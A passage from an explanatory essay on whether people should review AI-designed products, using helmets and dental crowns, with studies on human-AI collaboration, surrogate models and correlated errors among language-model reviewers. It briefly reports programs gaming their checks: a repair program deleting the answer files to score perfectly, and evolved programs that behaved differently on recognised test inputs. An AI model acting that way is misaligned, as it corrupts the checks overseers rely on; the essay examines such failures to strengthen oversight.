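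In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers have since published a much larger synthesis of studies of generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and as of October 2026 the synthesis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g = -0.35$). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to $-0.20$ without the outliers. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The synthesis includes only peer-reviewed work, which usually tests older models.

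A reanalysis from September 2026 looked at doctors. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, took 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas from two earlier studies and compared the doctor alone, the doctor with AI, and the AI alone. Doctors gave a probability $p$ of disease, and their score was

$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not. A doctor who says 80% scores 0.96 when the disease is present and 0.36 when it isn't.

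In all six settings, doctors with AI scored higher on average than doctors alone and lower than the AI alone. For melanoma, AI support raised the doctors' score by 0.084 but left it 0.021 below the model's. The improvements for X-rays were much smaller, and in two of the six settings the gain over unaided doctors could have been due to chance. A hospital that wanted the best average score on these cases would have done better to use the model's answer alone.

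Khosravi and Huo contrast this with a programming benchmark built for collaboration, where the AI alone solved 0.67% of the problems, people alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%. The benchmark reports only totals, and the problems were clearly hard for the AI, so a stronger model might change this ranking.

Designing a product involves both predicting measurable results and noticing unexpected hazards. Predicting a helmet's peak deceleration is like reading an X-ray, since the question is fixed and someone can check the answer. A person who overrules a good model on such a question may well make things worse. Noticing a hazard that nobody listed is different, because no model has produced a score for the person to overrule. Average accuracy can also mislead about safety, because a system could make fewer mistakes overall than a team of engineers and still release more products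 with dangerous faults.

### What has helped reviewers

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments, according to *Trusting the Tool*. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that such measures often make software less usable and less pleasant, so busy reviewers may look for ways around them. Committing first also doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since the pathologists made their own estimates first and still gave up 38 correct answers.

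AI explanations have mixed effects. They can make people trust wrong advice more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task. A highlighted thin spot on a crown meets that condition because a technician can measure it, but a paragraph on why a helmet is safe probably doesn't. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 synthesis linked them to larger gains over people working alone. In the melanoma study, doctors did slightly worse when the AI's advice came with explanations.

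Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. The 2026 synthesis found better results when they handled different parts of a task, which supports the task-by-task approach. But this is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. The 2024 review found only three experiments with a division of work fixed in advance, too few to tell whether it helps.

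For hazard analysis, Siddique recommends that engineers think through the hazards themselves before reading the AI's list. The engineers and the AI can make separate lists for a lead engineer to merge, or the engineers can write a list first and then ask the AI what is missing. As an invented example, suppose a helmet has 100 hazards, and an engineer and an AI would each find 60 alone. If each misses hazards independently of the other, the merged list has 84. If the engineer reads the AI's list first and then finds only a fifth of the 40 hazards the AI missed, the total is 68. Working separately would gain nothing if both missed the same hazards.

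The drone experiment suggests a similar order for choosing, with numbers before pictures. Xu, Martelaro and McComb recommend this order and showing fewer options at a time, but they didn't test whether seeing the numbers first leads to a better product.

### A trial that would settle it

Khosravi and Huo set a sensible standard for keeping a person in the process: the combination has to beat both alternatives. If $\Delta_H$ is its average gain over people alone and $\Delta_A$ its gain over AI alone, a company keeps it only when

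$$\Delta_H > \delta_H \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_A > \delta_A$$

where each $\delta$ is the smallest gain that would justify the trouble. Measuring both gains is expensive because somebody has to repeat work that is already finished. Their method repeats a random selection of tasks, and favours those with results that are hard to predict and the comparison that is harder to settle. In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, it correctly found that the combination beat both in 77% of trials, against 65% for a standard method. When the two were equally hard, it did worse than the standard method.

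A trial for consumer products could use dental crowns, because a laboratory can collect thousands of designs. It would check the same designs in four ways: technicians without AI, automatic checks alone, automatic checks followed by a technician who sees the software's score, and automatic checks followed by a technician who records a verdict before seeing the score. The organisers would plant faults that pass the automatic checks, including some that no written requirement mentions. They would count the dangerous faults each method released, the sound designs it rejected and the hours it took. Judges who don't know how a crown was checked would decide what counts as a fault, preferably after physical tests, so that a performance formula wouldn't predetermine the result, as one did for the drones.

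The faults would have to be rare, because a technician who finds one in every ten crowns will stay alert. Measuring a catch rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 faulty designs. If one crown in 191 is faulty, each route with a reviewer would need about 19,000 crowns. Forty technicians could check that many in about a week at five minutes per crown, though the trial would need to be larger if some technicians were much better than others.

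## Do automatic checks measure what makes a product safe?

The crown example assumed that automatic checks catch 90% of faulty designs. A company can't calculate that figure from its own records, because faulty crowns that passed look the same there as sound ones. It has to work out how a faulty design could pass. The formalised requirement may leave something out, or the simulation behind the check may be wrong. A large search may pick a design that scored well by chance, and an AI reviewer may make the same mistake as the AI designer.

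### What the check leaves out

In laboratory tests, technicians fasten a helmet firmly before they drop it, but a child may leave the strap loose, so that the helmet slides back in a fall and exposes the forehead. A program that scores designs only on these tests gives no extra credit for a buckle that a six-year-old can tighten, and might select a design without one to save a few grams.

Tan cites Zave and Jackson's 1997 argument that meeting a specification gives people what they need only if certain facts about the world also hold. A strap that does not stretch will keep the helmet on only if the child does it up. The laboratory tests whether the strap stretches and assumes that the child will do it up.

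An automatic check can go wrong when someone formalises the original requirement, or when someone writes the program that tests for it. A mathematical proof can sometimes show that the program tests for the formalised requirement correctly. But according to Tan, a proof generally cannot show that the formalised requirement is faithful to an original written in ordinary language. The original wording may be ambiguous, someone may copy a limit wrongly, or everyone may rely on an unwritten convention, such as the load at which a limit applies. A committee's approval shows that people accepted the formalised requirement, but they may have been wrong.

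This matters even if the program itself is perfect. Tan's comparison between automatic release and people then becomes exact:

$$d_{gate} - d_M = P(E)\,\big[\,q_M(E) - \gamma\,\big]$$

As before, $P(E)$ is the share of designs that software releases, $q_M(E)$ is the error rate people would have had on those designs, and $\gamma$ is the share of released designs that pass the check but fail the original requirement. Suppose software releases 80% of crowns, technicians would have got 1% of those wrong, and people handle the rest as well as they did before. If $\gamma$ is 0.4%, automation raises the share of good crowns by about half a percentage point. If $\gamma$ is 2%, automation lowers it by 0.8 points, and improving the program will not help. Tan warns that $\gamma$ may be difficult or impossible to estimate.

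A public example is the Savey Meal-bot, a recipe generator that the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched in June 2023 to turn customers' leftovers into meals. Newshub (2023) reported that when Liam Hehir, a political commentator, entered ammonia and bleach, he got a recipe for an "aromatic water mix" that would give off poisonous chloramine gas. The recipe recommended serving it chilled. Other users got recipes for a sandwich spread with ant poison and for bread coated in methanol, glue and turpentine.

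The chain's owner, Foodstuffs, told Newshub that it had built in rules to keep out items that aren't ingredients, but those rules evidently missed bleach. Gizmodo's *Supermarket AI Offers Recipe for Mom’s Famous Mustard Gas* mentions that the site also required at least three ingredients, which a program can check much more easily than whether the result is safe to eat. According to the site's small print, no human reviewed the recipes.

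These reports don't give a failure rate. Foodstuffs said the bot had produced 35,000 meal ideas, and at least some of the dangerous ones came from people who typed in poisons to see what would happen. Newshub mentions no injuries, and when its reporters tried the bot, it mostly failed to recognise what they entered. A current language model would probably refuse to use bleach. But a list of forbidden items covers only what somebody thought of, as does a list of ways to misuse a helmet.

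The helmet company can respond by widening the requirement. It can add a drop test with a slack strap, search accident reports for other kinds of misuse, and ask a second team to formalise the original requirement independently. If the two formalised versions differ, at least one team has misread the original. After each change, the company also has to rerun every check that depends on the old version.

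### High scores from faulty simulators

A complete requirement is little use if the simulator gets the physics wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about programs that improve designs by imitating evolution. Bentley, who warned that high scores are often cheats, is a co-author.

In one of the stories, from 1997, Robert Feldt wanted software to control the cable that brings an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a carrier. Designs scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Designs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the recorded values rolled over to zero and some of the most violent stops got the best scores.

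Fixing one error may only expose another. A group of physicists used a program to look for a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to rule this out, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues also describe an automatic repair program whose candidates suddenly all scored perfectly because one of them had deleted the files containing the correct answers. This example is more relevant now that design agents can write and delete files, so a company should keep its checking software and reference results where the agent can't change them.

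The contributors sent in their most surprising stories, so the collection shows that such failures happen but not how often. Most were also easy to spot. For example, a perfect score for stopping a bomber looks suspicious. A foam model that overestimates protection in hard impacts by 10% would be harder to notice and could do more harm.

### Car models outside their training range

Surrogate models add another source of error, because they only approximate the simulator. Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, tested five of them, all trained on the same 436 simulations of one type of saloon car. The researchers, most of them at Siemens, measured how well each predicted the air pressure over a car's surface:

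$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{p} - p \rVert}{\lVert p \rVert}$$

Here $p$ is the pressure from the full simulation and $\hat{p}$ is the surrogate's prediction. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting zero pressure everywhere scores 1. The table gives the errors, before any retraining, on new cars of the familiar type and on four other sets of vehicles. The Ahmed and Windsor bodies are simplified car shapes that researchers use for testing.

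| Surrogate | Familiar type | Production-style cars | SUVs | Ahmed body | Windsor body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transolver | 0.042 | 1.020 | 0.733 | 1.041 | 0.794 |
| GeoTransolver | 0.037 | 1.271 | 0.845 | 0.988 | 0.744 |
| DoMINO | 0.186 | 0.794 | 0.687 | 1.242 | 1.519 |
| X-MeshGraphNet | 0.278 | 1.194 | 1.110 | 2.036 | 0.900 |
| GINO | 0.268 | 0.865 | 0.582 | 1.043 | 0.790 |

Nearly half of the predictions for unfamiliar vehicles were worse than predicting zero pressure. GeoTransolver was the most accurate on familiar cars and the least accurate on production-style ones, so a company could not have foreseen the problem from good results on the usual test set.

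The other simulations used different solvers, turbulence models and wind speeds as well as different shapes. Part of each "error" may therefore be disagreement between two simulators, and nobody compared either with a real car. These differences make it impossible to tell how much an unusual shape alone would matter. But a carmaker that moves to a new class of vehicle and a new solver at the same time would face the same combination of changes.

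An alarm that goes off when a shape is far from the training data would have worked poorly here. Transolver and GeoTransolver made larger errors on the production-style cars than on the Windsor body, even though the production-style cars were closer in shape to the training cars.

Retraining a model improves some predictions but can make others worse. After retraining on ten simulations of the production-style cars, Transolver's error on them fell from 1.02 to about 0.20, but its error on the original cars rose from 0.042 to 0.350. Nerrise and colleagues found that including suitable old simulations in the retraining limited the error on the original cars to 0.096 without increasing the error on the production-style cars. After retraining on SUVs, DoMINO predicted surface pressure and friction better than a version trained only on SUVs, but its error in total drag was nearly three times as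 large. A company therefore has to repeat its old tests after every update and test how well the model predicts the specific quantity its acceptance rule uses.

*HGPTrans* (2026), which presents a drag model, also says that surrogates tend to capture differences between families of vehicles better than small differences within one family. An optimiser refining a single car works almost entirely within one family, where the real differences may be smaller than the surrogate's errors. *HGPTrans* recommends such models for early screening and a full simulation for final validation. *CarBench* (2025) offers a common test on 8,150 simulated cars of several body types, but all the data come from one kind of simulation at a fixed wind speed, so the test can't reveal errors that appear when the solver changes.

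None of these studies ran an optimiser on the surrogate to test whether it would choose designs the surrogate gets wrong. Errors in predicted drag also don't usually injure anyone. A surrogate for roof crush or helmet foam could fail in the same way, but we can't tell from the air-pressure figures how badly.

The usual way to correct a surrogate's errors is to run the full solver on the best designs, add the results to the training data and search again. This would not have helped Feldt, because the loophole was in the simulator itself. A second solver written by other people might have revealed it.

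### The luck in a top score

Even a simulator without loopholes makes small errors, and picking the highest score favours designs whose errors happen to flatter them. Suppose each design has a true quality $Q$, and its score $S$ includes a random error $\varepsilon$:

$$S = Q + \varepsilon$$

Let $Q$ and $\varepsilon$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution averages $m_n$, the best score among $n$ designs averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$. For 10 designs, $m_n$ is about 1.54, so the winner scores about 2.2 on average.

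Nobody can tell from the score how much of it is quality. But quality and error vary equally and add up to the score, so on average each accounts for half of it:

$$E[Q \mid S] = \frac{S}{2}$$

The winner's true value is therefore about 1.1. The last column of the next table adds a rare large error, which I discuss below.

| Designs searched | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement | True quality with rare large errors |
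|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Without the rare errors, searching more designs still leads to a better one. The top-scoring design out of 1,000 is about twice as good as the top-scoring design out of 10, but its score overstates its quality by twice as much.

That overstatement matters when a design has to meet a fixed limit. Suppose a helmet's peak deceleration must stay under 300 g, and the liners in a search have true peaks averaging 310 g, with a standard deviation of 10 g. The surrogate's errors also have a standard deviation of 10 g. In a search of 10 liners, the liner with the lowest predicted peak has a prediction of about 288 g, but its true peak averages 299 g, and nearly half of such winners would fail. In a search of 1,000, the winner has a predicted peak of about 264 g and a true peak of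 about 287 g, and around 4% would fail. The larger search gives a safer helmet, but the average overstatement grows from about 11 g to 23 g, so a 15 g safety margin that covers it after the small search would be too small after the large one.

For the last column, suppose that one design in 1,000, whatever its quality, gets 20 extra points because of a fault in the simulator. A search of 10 designs has a 1% chance of including such a design. A search of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a design with the extra points nearly always wins. These designs are no better than average, so the winner of the large search is now slightly worse, on average, than the winner of the small one. If the fault favours bad designs, as Feldt's did, the result is worse still. If the affected designs had a true quality of −3, the winner of the large search would average about −1.1, which is worse than picking a design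 at random.

Real errors rarely match the calculation's assumptions this neatly. An error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change which one scores highest, and luck has little effect if designs differ far more in quality than in error. The calculation is most relevant late in a search, when the remaining candidates are similar.

The remedy is to retest the finalists with a different solver or a physical measurement, because repeating the same simulation would reproduce the same error. In the example without rare errors, giving all 1,000 designs a second, independent test and averaging the two scores would raise the winner's quality from 2.3 to about 2.6. Retesting only the top 30 would achieve nearly all of that gain. If the second test helps to choose the winner, the winner's result on that test is also likely to be too high, so the company needs a third test of the chosen design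 to get an unbiased estimate. Yu and colleagues, whose automated reviewer ends the search at a score of 85, sent only their top scorer for outside review, so nobody knows whether a runner-up was better.

### AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

A company might instead ask a second language model to review the first one's design. This helps more if the two models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer.

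In a set of 71 models, pairs agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, with more options per question, pairs agreed on 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

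Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people who got these questions wrong would probably also agree more often than chance. The figures also cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show what share of a designer's faults a reviewer would miss.

Kim and colleagues came closer to that question by using some models to mark the others' answers. The markers overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrated stronger models because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A company that uses a cheap model to check an expensive one could therefore reject good designs as well as pass bad ones.

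Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. They measured how alike two models were with

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

where $c_{obs}$ is how often the two models agree and $c_{exp}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. A value of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 means complete agreement.

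AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, partly because accurate models resemble each other. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model to be right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order.

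Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. If that has continued, newer reviewers will make fewer mistakes but share more of them with the designer. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested design review. A reviewer that can run a simulation may also catch errors it would miss by reading alone.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind may achieve little. Suppose each of three models misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss only one fault in 1,000. But if every model misses the same 5% of faults, the three together miss about 50 in 1,000, and a fourth would hardly change that. Surrogates can have the same problem. All five of Nerrise and colleagues' models were trained on the same simulations, and all five did badly on every unfamiliar set.

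It is better to check the design with a different method, such as a solver, a measurement or a person who hasn't seen the AI's verdict. Tan would still let a company use agreement between models as a warning sign, provided it has measured how often the designs they agree on turn out to be faulty. Calibrated release measures this rate by counting actual faults. The method can still be valid if the models share many mistakes, but it may have to send more designs to people.

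### What a physical test adds

The result of testing a physical prototype doesn't depend on simulator errors, such as memory overflows, or on what a language model learned. A drop test of the finished helmet can therefore expose an inaccurate surrogate model, a score that was high by chance, or a mistake that two AI reviewers share, as long as the fault shows up under the test conditions.

Accurate measurement does little to fix an incomplete safety requirement. If a laboratory always tightens the strap before testing a helmet, it will pass one that slips when a child wears it loosely, however accurate the instruments are. To catch this problem, someone has to add a test with the strap loose.

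A design process can also end up optimizing for a fixed physical test. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tested small self-copying programs and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The test always used the same inputs. Programs that stopped copying when they received those inputs passed, then copied faster than he had meant to allow. Varying the inputs helped only partly. Ofria solved the problem by tracking how fast the programs copied themselves in the main experiment.

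A helmet search that uses physical drops at a few fixed points could exploit those points, just as a search that uses simulated drops could. A company can reduce this risk by testing the final design at newly chosen impact points that the search never used. Monitoring helmets in use corresponds to Ofria's final fix, but it starts only after children are wearing the helmets.

Custom-made goods are harder to test this way, because a dental laboratory can't fit a crown that it has crushed in a test. It can duplicate a sample of its crowns and break the duplicates, which shows how strong the software's crowns usually are but doesn't test the one a patient receives.

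### Which safeguards need a person

Software can carry out much of this checking. The table separates that work from the decisions that remain.

| Safeguard | What software or machines can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the requirement | Search accident reports and draft new limits | Decide whether the limits match what users need |
| Run a full solver | Simulate the finalists and flag disagreements | Choose a suitable model and investigate odd results |
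| Test finalists afresh | Select and retest them by a rule set in advance | Nothing for each design, once the rule exists |
| Build prototypes | Drop them and record the forces | Choose harsh conditions, notice unexpected damage and watch children use the helmet |
| Use independent methods | Run them and compare the answers | Judge whether the methods could share an error |

The first row most deserves a person's time. Tan says that an authorised person must judge whether a formalised requirement is faithful to the one written in ordinary language, because no computation can decide this. An AI system may draft the formalised version, but a person has to accept it.

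A person doesn't have to inspect every design. For example, once experts had reviewed a dental laboratory's requirements and tested a sample of its crowns, software could check the rest.

### Comparing predictions with real helmets

A company could find out how serious these problems are by building the designs its software recommends. It would run 30 separate searches of 1,000 helmet designs each, starting from different candidates. From each search it would take the best design overall, the best of the first 10 and one chosen at random, and record the predicted peak deceleration of each. It would also ask engineers to produce 30 designs from the same written requirement, using AI however they liked.

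Technicians who don't know where each helmet came from would then drop all 120 designs and compare the measured peaks with the predictions. If the earlier example is about right, the random designs would match their predictions on average, the best of 10 would be about 11 g worse than predicted, and the best of 1,000 about 23 g worse. Thirty designs of each kind would be enough to measure these averages to within about 4 g, or somewhat less precisely if the drops vary. A few very large gaps between the measured and predicted peaks of the winning designs would suggest a loophole in the simulator.

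The technicians would next test the same designs under conditions the written requirement doesn't cover, with loose straps, new impact points and headforms of different proportions. If the software's helmets do as well as the engineers' in the standard drops but worse in these tests, the fault would lie in the requirement, and a better solver wouldn't fix it. If they do as well in both, the case for having engineers direct each design would be much weaker, at least for helmets.

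The standard tests alone would use nearly 1,000 helmets, because each design needs at least eight. Even if none of 30 winners failed, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. The trial could show which safeguards are worth paying for, but a company would still have to test any helmet it planned to sell.

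## What human correction adds: dental crowns and aligners

A dental laboratory can compare ways of designing a crown far more cheaply than a helmet company can compare helmets. For the same damaged tooth, it can produce three designs: one generated by AI software, one generated by that software and corrected by a technician, and one made entirely by a technician in ordinary design software. It can then make, measure and break all three crowns.

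In these comparisons, AI designs usually fit about as well as technicians' designs and are about as strong. Correction seems to help mainly with how the crown meets the opposing teeth. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory tests and computer analyses, so it doesn't show whether correction makes a crown last longer in patients.

### From scan to crown

A dentist grinds the damaged tooth down to a stump, then scans the stump, the neighbouring teeth and the teeth that bite against it. Design software finds the *margin*, the line around the stump where the crown will end. It shapes the inside of the crown to match the stump, leaving a thin space for cement and removing any overhang that would stop the crown from sliding on, and then generates the outside. After a machine mills or prints the crown, the dentist tries it on the stump, grinds down any high spots and cements it in place.

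Older programs often base a crown's outer surface on a library of standard tooth shapes, whereas AI programs learn from data on many real teeth or crowns. Dentbird, a Korean program used in several of the studies below, relies on a generative adversarial network, according to *Head-to-Head* (Vorovenci, Perieanu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 14 studies. Such a system trains two networks together, one that generates crowns and one that classifies each crown as real or generated, until the second can no longer distinguish the two. Most suppliers don't disclose their training data, so a laboratory can't look up whether the data included patients like its own.

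The software also needs a scan that covers enough of the mouth. Broll, Goldhacker and colleagues (2025), in *Morphological effects of input data quantity in AI-powered dental crown design*, deleted a lower molar from the scans of 30 patients and used Dentbird to design a replacement. A scan of the surrounding quarter of the mouth worked as well as a full one. When the scan showed only the adjacent and opposing teeth, the shapes were worse and the program failed more often. A laboratory could prevent that problem without a technician by automatically rejecting scans that are too small. But the patients were all between 22 and 31 and had at least 28 teeth. Many people who need crowns are older and have worn or missing teeth, which may make their crowns harder for the software to design.

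### Fit, bite and strength

*Fit* is how closely the crown matches the stump. A wide gap at the margin can let the cement dissolve and bacteria leak in, which may lead to decay, inflamed gums or a loose crown. *A Systematic Review of the Accuracy of Crowns Designed Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats gaps of up to 120 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) as acceptable, slightly more than the thickness of a sheet of office paper. AI crowns generally stayed within that limit.

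*Bite contact* is where and how firmly the crown meets the opposing teeth. A crown that is too high takes the force of each bite before the other teeth do, which can cause discomfort, wear or jaw problems. One that is too low makes the other teeth do more of the chewing. A dentist can grind down a high crown during the visit, but adding material to a low one is harder.

*Fracture resistance* is the force needed to break the crown. Laboratories often age crowns in a machine that simulates chewing before pressing on them until they break.

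Researchers often summarise a crown's shape in one number. Broll, Goldhacker and colleagues placed 8,192 points on the biting surface of each AI molar and the same number on the real molar it replaced, then calculated the average distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface:

$$d(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\min_{q \in Q}\lVert p-q\rVert + \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\min_{p \in P}\lVert q-p\rVert\right)$$

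Here $P$ is the set of points on the AI crown and $Q$ the set on the real tooth. A crown can have a low average distance even if one cusp (a raised point on the biting surface) is a fraction of a millimetre too high, which the patient will notice. Broll, Goldhacker and colleagues therefore also measured the number, position and depth of the contacts. Correlations between their measures were mostly weak (median 0.19), so accepting crowns on overall shape alone could let through many with a poor bite.

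### Twenty-five front teeth

*Can deep learning-designed anterior tooth-borne crown fulfill morphologic, aesthetic, and functional criteria* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2024) seems to show a large benefit from correction. It used scans of 25 upper front teeth that dentists had prepared for crowns, and compared three designs for each tooth: an unedited AI design, the same design after a technician's edits, and a technician's design made without AI.

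Researchers measured the path that the lower front teeth follow against the back of the crown as the jaw slides forward. On average, the path on the unedited AI crowns deviated by 290 µm from the path on the technician's design. After a technician edited the AI crowns, the deviation was 132 µm. The length and average slope of the path didn't differ significantly among the three designs, and neither did the measures of appearance.

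However, the standard for comparison was also a technician's design. A technician's edits will almost inevitably make an AI crown more like one that a technician designed, whether or not they make it suit the patient better. The bias would be even stronger if the same technician had edited the AI crown and designed the one it was compared with.

Suppose the path on the AI crown was 50 µm from the path that suited the patient, and the technician's was 240 µm from it on the other side, so the two designs were 290 µm apart. Editing the AI crown to within 132 µm of the technician's would put it 108 µm from the path that suited the patient. The real error would more than double, even though the measured deviation from the technician's design fell by more than half.

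It's possible to work out how good the technician's design must be to rule this out. Let $S$ be the path on the software's crown, $E$ the path after edits, $D$ the path on the technician's design and $T$ the path that suits the patient. If the deviations behave like ordinary distances, then

$$|S-T| - |E-T| \;\ge\; |S-D| - |E-D| - 2\,|D-T|$$

The left side is the real improvement. With the study's averages, the right side is 158 µm minus twice the technician's error. So the edits helped on average if the technician's designs were, on average, within 79 µm of the ideal. If they were further off, the edits may still have helped, but these figures can't show it.

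Technicians may well be less consistent than that. In an experiment by Nagata and colleagues, summarised by Vorovenci and colleagues, five technicians designed the same back teeth. The biting surfaces deviated by about 276 µm on average with ordinary software and about 26 µm with AI assistance. The experiment used a different measure and different teeth from the front-tooth study, so these figures can't be taken as the technician's error in that study. Greater consistency with AI also doesn't prove that the designs were right, since all five could have shared a mistake.

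### Five designs for one molar

Broll, Hahnel and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of digital crown design software on morphology, occlusal characteristics, fracture force*, a study in the January 2026 issue of *Dental Materials*, used a fairer yardstick. They scanned an artificial lower molar before grinding it down, so they could compare each crown with the tooth it replaced. Dental Tribune, a trade publication, lists the five kinds of design they tested:

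- a standard design from the tooth library in exocad, a widely used program, with little manual input
- an exocad design that a technician completed and refined
- an AI design from 3Shape's Automate
- an AI design from Dentbird, with little manual input
- an exocad design based on the original tooth

The researchers milled the crowns and measured the gaps at the margin, which were similar in every group. They then aged the crowns with temperature changes and repeated loading. Vorovenci and colleagues report that the loading was 1.2 million chewing strokes of 50 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 5 kg, and that no crown failed before the final breaking test.

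The technician's crowns came closest to the original shape, but the AI crowns worked about as well, judging by their contacts with the opposing teeth. No design reproduced the natural contacts, and none touched every opposing tooth it should have, mainly because of errors at one cusp on the tongue side. The technician's crowns had this problem too, so human correction wouldn't necessarily fix it.

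A technician can make a weak library design for a crown much stronger, but AI programs reached similar strength without one. Dental Tribune reports that a technician's work significantly improved fracture resistance, "underscoring the continued importance of human expertise", but the improvement was over the standard library designs, which were the weakest. Broll, Hahnel and colleagues found the AI designs comparable in strength to the technician's. Vorovenci and colleagues give a median breaking force of about 1,983 N for the AI crowns, the highest of any group, and 1,186 N for the library ones.

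The experiment also had no group in which a technician corrected an AI design, so it can't show what correction adds to one. It tested replacements for a single artificial molar, and both programs might do worse on a more unusual tooth.

Breaking crowns may be a poor way to detect design skill. In an earlier test by Chen and colleagues, which Vorovenci and colleagues also summarise, crowns designed by an AI program, an expert technician and a dental student broke at average forces of 1,556, 1,486 and 1,426 N. Forces varied so much within each group that the differences could easily have been chance. If the test can't separate an expert's crowns from a student's, equal strength is little evidence that the AI matches the expert in other ways.

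The next table gives the main results for each arrangement, including the design times discussed in the following pages. The "technician alone" column covers technicians using ordinary design software.

| Measure | AI alone | AI, then technician | Technician alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-tooth path, deviation from a technician's design | 290 µm | 132 µm | 0 by definition |
| Strength of the artificial molar's crown | Highest median, about 1,983 N | Not tested | Comparable to AI |
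| Shape of the artificial molar's crown | Further from the original tooth | Not tested | Closest to the original tooth |
| Time to design an implant crown | 83 seconds | 322 seconds | 370 seconds |

### Where correction could help

A crown can look less like the original tooth without being worse. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Automated Design of Anterior and Posterior Crowns* (Hlaing, Karasan and colleagues, 2026) compared unedited designs from Dentbird with those from a conventional automatic program, using dental models with five kinds of bite. The AI crowns deviated more from the original teeth but scored better on the World Dental Federation's criteria for clinical quality, especially for back teeth, where they had better margins, contours and contacts with neighbouring teeth. The technician's advantage in shape in the molar study may therefore matter little to a patient.

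The AI program did well on normal bites but less well on front teeth with gaps between them. Software can measure a gap in the scan before anyone designs the crown, so a laboratory could use this result to decide which designs to send to a technician. The laboratory would need more cases first, because the researchers scanned each model ten times, and ten scans of one model vary less than scans of ten patients.

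Bite contact is the other likely place for correction. *Tooth morphology, internal fit, occlusion, and proximal contacts of dental crowns* (Cho, Yi and colleagues, 2024) compared crowns designed for 30 back teeth by two AI programs, Dentbird and Automate, and by an experienced technician. A review, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Computer-Aided Design (CAD)* (2026), gives the study's averages. The technician's crowns had 5.5 contacts with the opposing teeth, against 4.3 to 4.5 for the AI crowns. The inner gap was 59 µm for Dentbird, 65 µm for the technician and 83 µm for Automate. Because Dentbird's crowns had significantly fewer contacts than the technician's but a slightly smaller inner gap, a laboratory that used Dentbird would have more reason to check the bite than the inside of the crown.

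*Evaluation of the accuracy, occlusal contact and clinical applications of zirconia crowns* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that the space above the biting surface was 1.8 times as large for an AI-designed crown as for a human-designed one. The researchers made ten copies of each crown. These copies show how accurately a laboratory can reproduce a design, but they provide little evidence of how AI and human designs differ in general.

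### How much time correction takes

Correcting every design uses up most of the time that AI saves. In the study of implant crowns (which attach to a post in the jaw) by Cho and colleagues, an AI design took 83 seconds on average, or 322 seconds with a technician's edits. A technician working without AI took 370 seconds. The edits therefore reduced the saving from 287 seconds per crown (78%) to 49 (13%). At that rate, a laboratory that makes 10,000 crowns a year would save about 135 hours instead of about 800.

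Vorovenci and colleagues conclude that AI cuts design time by 40 to 90%. That range leaves out the edited implant crowns and a study of crowns on natural teeth, in which AI cut design and optimisation time by 27%, from 6.2 minutes to 4.5. They also write that editing the implant crowns didn't significantly increase design time, although by their own figures it nearly quadrupled. They report that designing a single crown took 99 minutes with AI and 397 without, but those figures were probably in seconds.

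A laboratory could save more by editing only some designs. If technicians edit a share $r$ of the crowns and each edit takes the average time, the average design time in seconds is

$$t = 83 + 239\,r$$

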